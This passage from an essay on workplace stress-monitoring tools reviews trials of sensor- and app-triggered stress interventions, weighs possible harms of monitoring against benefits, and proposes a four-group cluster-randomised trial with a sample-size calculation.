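An employer with a stress tool could easily count how many high scores led to an offer of help, how many employees accepted, and how long they waited for it. None of these studies gives these figures. Without them, a vendor's claim that a tool "identifies people who need support" is not evidence that anyone received support.

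### Trials of help triggered by sensing

Some researchers have bypassed managers by having software offer employees help as soon as it detects stress. *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management* (Kunas, Jung and colleagues, May 2026) reports a pilot of an app called RELAX with 46 employees. For two three-week periods, participants wore a wristband that measured their pulse. If two measures of the variation between heartbeats passed a participant's personal thresholds for ten minutes, the app asked some questions and offered one of 179 short exercises, such as guided breathing. The app could also offer an exercise when a participant reported low mood.

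The results were mixed. Participants reported less chronic stress and had felt less agitated during their most recent stressful event, but their work-related stress did not change. One of the heart measures that the app treated as a sign of stress got worse. The fall in chronic stress was only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested many measures, so it may have been due to chance. Everyone used some version of the app, so the pilot can't show what would have happened without it.

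Suh, Howe and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction*, studied a system much closer to the office software that employers can buy. For four weeks, 43 employees of a large technology company let it analyse their email, meetings, faces and heart rate. It averaged five numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- how many emails the person had received;
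- how many meetings they had that day;
- how much of the day had passed;
- how much they frowned rather than smiled;
- their heart rate.

When this average or the person's own reports suggested unusually high stress, a chatbot proposed an exercise of less than five minutes. The third number alone raises the score by up to 0.2 between morning and evening, even if nothing stressful happens. Calendars also indicated stress no better than guessing in the study by Morshed and colleagues.

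Employees were less likely to respond when they had more meetings, so the system was less likely to reach them when they were busy. They were more likely to do an exercise they had postponed to a time of their choosing. Women had 59% lower odds than men of feeling less stressed afterwards, though only 14 women took part. The 43 participants came from a larger experiment with 86 people, in which Howe and colleagues (2022) examined the type and timing of the exercises. Suh and colleagues analysed only the group that received prompts based on stress, so they couldn't test whether those prompts reduced stress more than prompts at other times.

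The September 2026 trial of the Neurum app had a proper comparison group but no sensors. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *A Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Workplace Mental Health*, randomly assigned 102 working adults to use the app for four weeks and 99 others to a waiting list. Users logged their moods, and the app suggested exercises to suit them. Average stress scores fell from 13.0 to 6.3 among users and rose from 8.1 to 10.1 on the waiting list.

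The difference between those changes is 8.7 points, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. The users started out more stressed, and people with unusually high scores tend to improve anyway. By the end, the gap between the groups was only 3.8 points. Twenty-one users dropped out, compared with two people on the waiting list, and the analysis excluded them. If the app hadn't helped the users who left, excluding them would make the average improvement look too large. People who did more exercises didn't improve significantly more. The research team's affiliations include the company behind Neurum.

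Employers can also offer help without asking for daily reports. *A randomized controlled trial of an interactive digital therapeutic* (Rischer, Betz and colleagues, 2025) tested reviga, a self-guided programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy, on 290 adults with significant stress and burnout. Success in such a trial is a reason to offer staff the programme but not to monitor them.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces is more discouraging. In a 2024 paper, William Fleming of the University of Oxford analysed survey answers from 46,336 workers at 233 British organisations. Workers who had taken part in programmes such as resilience training, mindfulness or wellbeing apps were generally no better off than colleagues who hadn't. The workers weren't randomly assigned to programmes, and those who felt worse may have been more likely to join. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that identifying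 more employees under strain and sending them to the same programmes will improve their health.

None of these trials tested a dashboard that an employer had deployed. In all of the app studies, the software responded directly to the employee, so the studies did not test how a manager would react to the score. Even a strong result would therefore not address that reaction, which is the most common worry about workplace tools.

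### Small harms to many people

In the earlier example, a firm has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom are severely strained, and a tool flags 80 of those 100. If a nurse reaches half of the 80 and the help works for one in four of them, ten employees would no longer be severely strained.

Monitoring may also have raised everyone's stress a little. If the increase was only a quarter of the average effect that Ravid and colleagues found, and stress follows a bell curve, about 18 more employees would pass the threshold for severe strain. The firm would then have done more harm than good, even if nobody misused a score. But if the nurse reached all 80 and helped half of them recover, those 40 recoveries would clearly make the tool worthwhile.

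These rates are invented, but they illustrate why an evaluation has to include everyone the tool monitored, not only the employees who received help.

### What might make monitoring less harmful

The stated purpose of monitoring seems to affect what employees think of it more than how stressed they are. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring for appraisal, profit or preventing losses was associated with worse attitudes, while monitoring for safety or administration was associated with slightly better ones. But the correlation with stress was 0.15 for the first group of purposes, 0.16 for the second and 0.19 when employers gave no purpose. The 0.16 comes from only four samples, and the true correlation could be zero. None of the studies of monitoring for training measured stress, so the idea that monitoring for a friendly purpose reduces stress is untested.

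How employers use the results may matter more. Equitable Growth (2024), an American research organisation, concluded from a national survey that monitoring used to discipline or punish workers harms their health. This fits the accounts of emotion AI in performance reviews, though workers in punitive workplaces may feel unwell for many other reasons.

Employees who had more control over how and when monitoring happened viewed it more favourably (a correlation of 0.24) and considered it fairer (0.26). Openness about the monitoring correlated with satisfaction (0.38). But only two studies examined whether openness reduces stress, too few for Ravid and colleagues to analyse. An employer that explains its stress tool well may get fewer complaints without causing less strain.

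There was equally little research on whether it helps to report results for groups instead of individuals. Hiding individual scores from managers would probably reduce employees' fear of losing a promotion, but some people object to the analysis itself. One participant in the study by Roemmich and colleagues was happy to answer a staff survey because she could decide what to say, but did not want software inferring the answer from her writing or body.

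Employees might also design the system, or decide that they don't want it. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers resist surveillance, found that they commiserate with colleagues and use technical tricks, but that these tactics offer limited protection. It calls for design and policy led by workers. This is sensible because employees know which signals are misleading in their jobs and which uses they would fear. An experiment would have to test whether their involvement makes a stress tool less stressful.

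### A trial of monitoring and help together

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning whole workplaces, since employees in one office would soon learn whether their colleagues' managers could see scores. They could recruit 64 sites with about 50 employees each and divide them into four equal groups:

| Group | Stress tool | Who sees individual scores | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Nobody | What the employer already provides |
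| B | No | Nobody | Counselling and a workload review, offered to everyone |
| C | Yes | An outside nurse | The same, offered to people with high scores |
| D | Yes | The nurse and line managers | The same, offered to people with high scores |

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people vary) is fairly small, about half the average effect of monitoring on stress. To have an 80% chance of detecting it between two groups, researchers would need 392 people in each group if they assigned people individually. They would need more if they assigned whole sites, because colleagues share managers and deadlines and so tend to give similar answers. If differences between sites account for 2% of the variation in stress, each group would need about 776 people, or 16 sites of 50.

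The researchers should measure stress with a confidential questionnaire that employers never see, and collect sickness records for at least a year. They should not use the tool's scores as an outcome, since employees may mask their feelings. The analysis should still include people who refuse the tool.

An outside team should also record promotions, pay rises, disciplinary action, dismissals and resignations, including for employees who refused. Dismissals are rare enough that a trial of this size could miss a modest increase, so the team should interview employees who left and ask whether a score had been mentioned. Employees' representatives should help choose the tool and agree in advance what level of harm would stop the trial. In the EU, the tool would have to stay outside the ban on emotion recognition, for example by analysing calendars rather than faces.

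Comparing groups A and B would show whether the help works, and comparing C and D would show what happens when managers see the scores. For an employer deciding whether to buy a tool, the comparison of B and C matters most. If employees in group C ended up healthier than those in group B, monitoring would have added a benefit beyond an open offer of help. If group B did just as well, the employer could provide the counselling and the workload review without monitoring anyone.
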